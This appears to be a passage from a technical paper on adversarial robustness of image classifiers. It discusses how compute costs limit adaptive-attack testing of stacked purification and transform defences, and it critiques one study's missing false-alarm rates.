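An adaptive attacker must run the whole pipeline at every step, so slow stages also make testing slow. Lin and colleagues used 60 attack steps with two draws per step, or 120 purifications for each perturbation. At the speeds they measured for a full page, that takes about two minutes with the four-step purifier and an hour and a half with the 200-step version, not counting the backward passes. They ran the adaptive attack on the four-step version only, and tested two other purifiers on 20 pages instead of 60. A slow purifier's reported robustness can therefore stay high just because nobody has attacked it thoroughly.

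The number of possible pipelines also grows quickly with the number of stages. Three stages, each used at most once, give 16 pipelines when order counts and the empty pipeline is included. The method of Stalder and colleagues requires training a separate network for each pipeline, and several copies of each to measure the spread between runs. Stalder and colleagues lacked the resources to train those copies for their large adversarially trained networks.

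Bychkov and colleagues used about 25,000 hours of GPU time on their benchmark, which tests nine defences one at a time. They left out stacked defences because of the computation required. Testing every ordered pair of the nine would have added 72 combinations, even with each defence kept at a single strength.

Liu and colleagues tested many more combinations by using attacks that need less computation. They collected about 48,000 detection rates for 33 transforms, used singly, in pairs and in sets of five. Their detector works like feature squeezing. In their tests, three strong transforms, such as a mean filter, a median filter and a Wiener filter (another smoothing filter), detected nearly 100% of attacks, while some random sets of five detected none of the PGD examples. They recommend three strong transforms as a defence that needs less computation than BaRT's five random ones.

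However, they report no false-alarm rates for these combinations. Three smoothing filters in a row may also change many clean predictions, and detection rates alone would not show this, since even a filter that turned every picture plain grey would score well. They confirmed the recommendation using FGSM, C&W and PGD attacks on the bare classifier, so the results do not show how the stack performs against an adaptive attacker.

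Static attacks that need little compute can still save effort, because a stack that fails against them needs no further testing. Measuring clean accuracy takes even less compute and can also rule out a stack. A defence can gain at most 100 points of robust accuracy, so if all errors do equal harm, a stack that loses 10 points of clean accuracy cannot reduce total harm unless more than 9% of inputs are adversarial.
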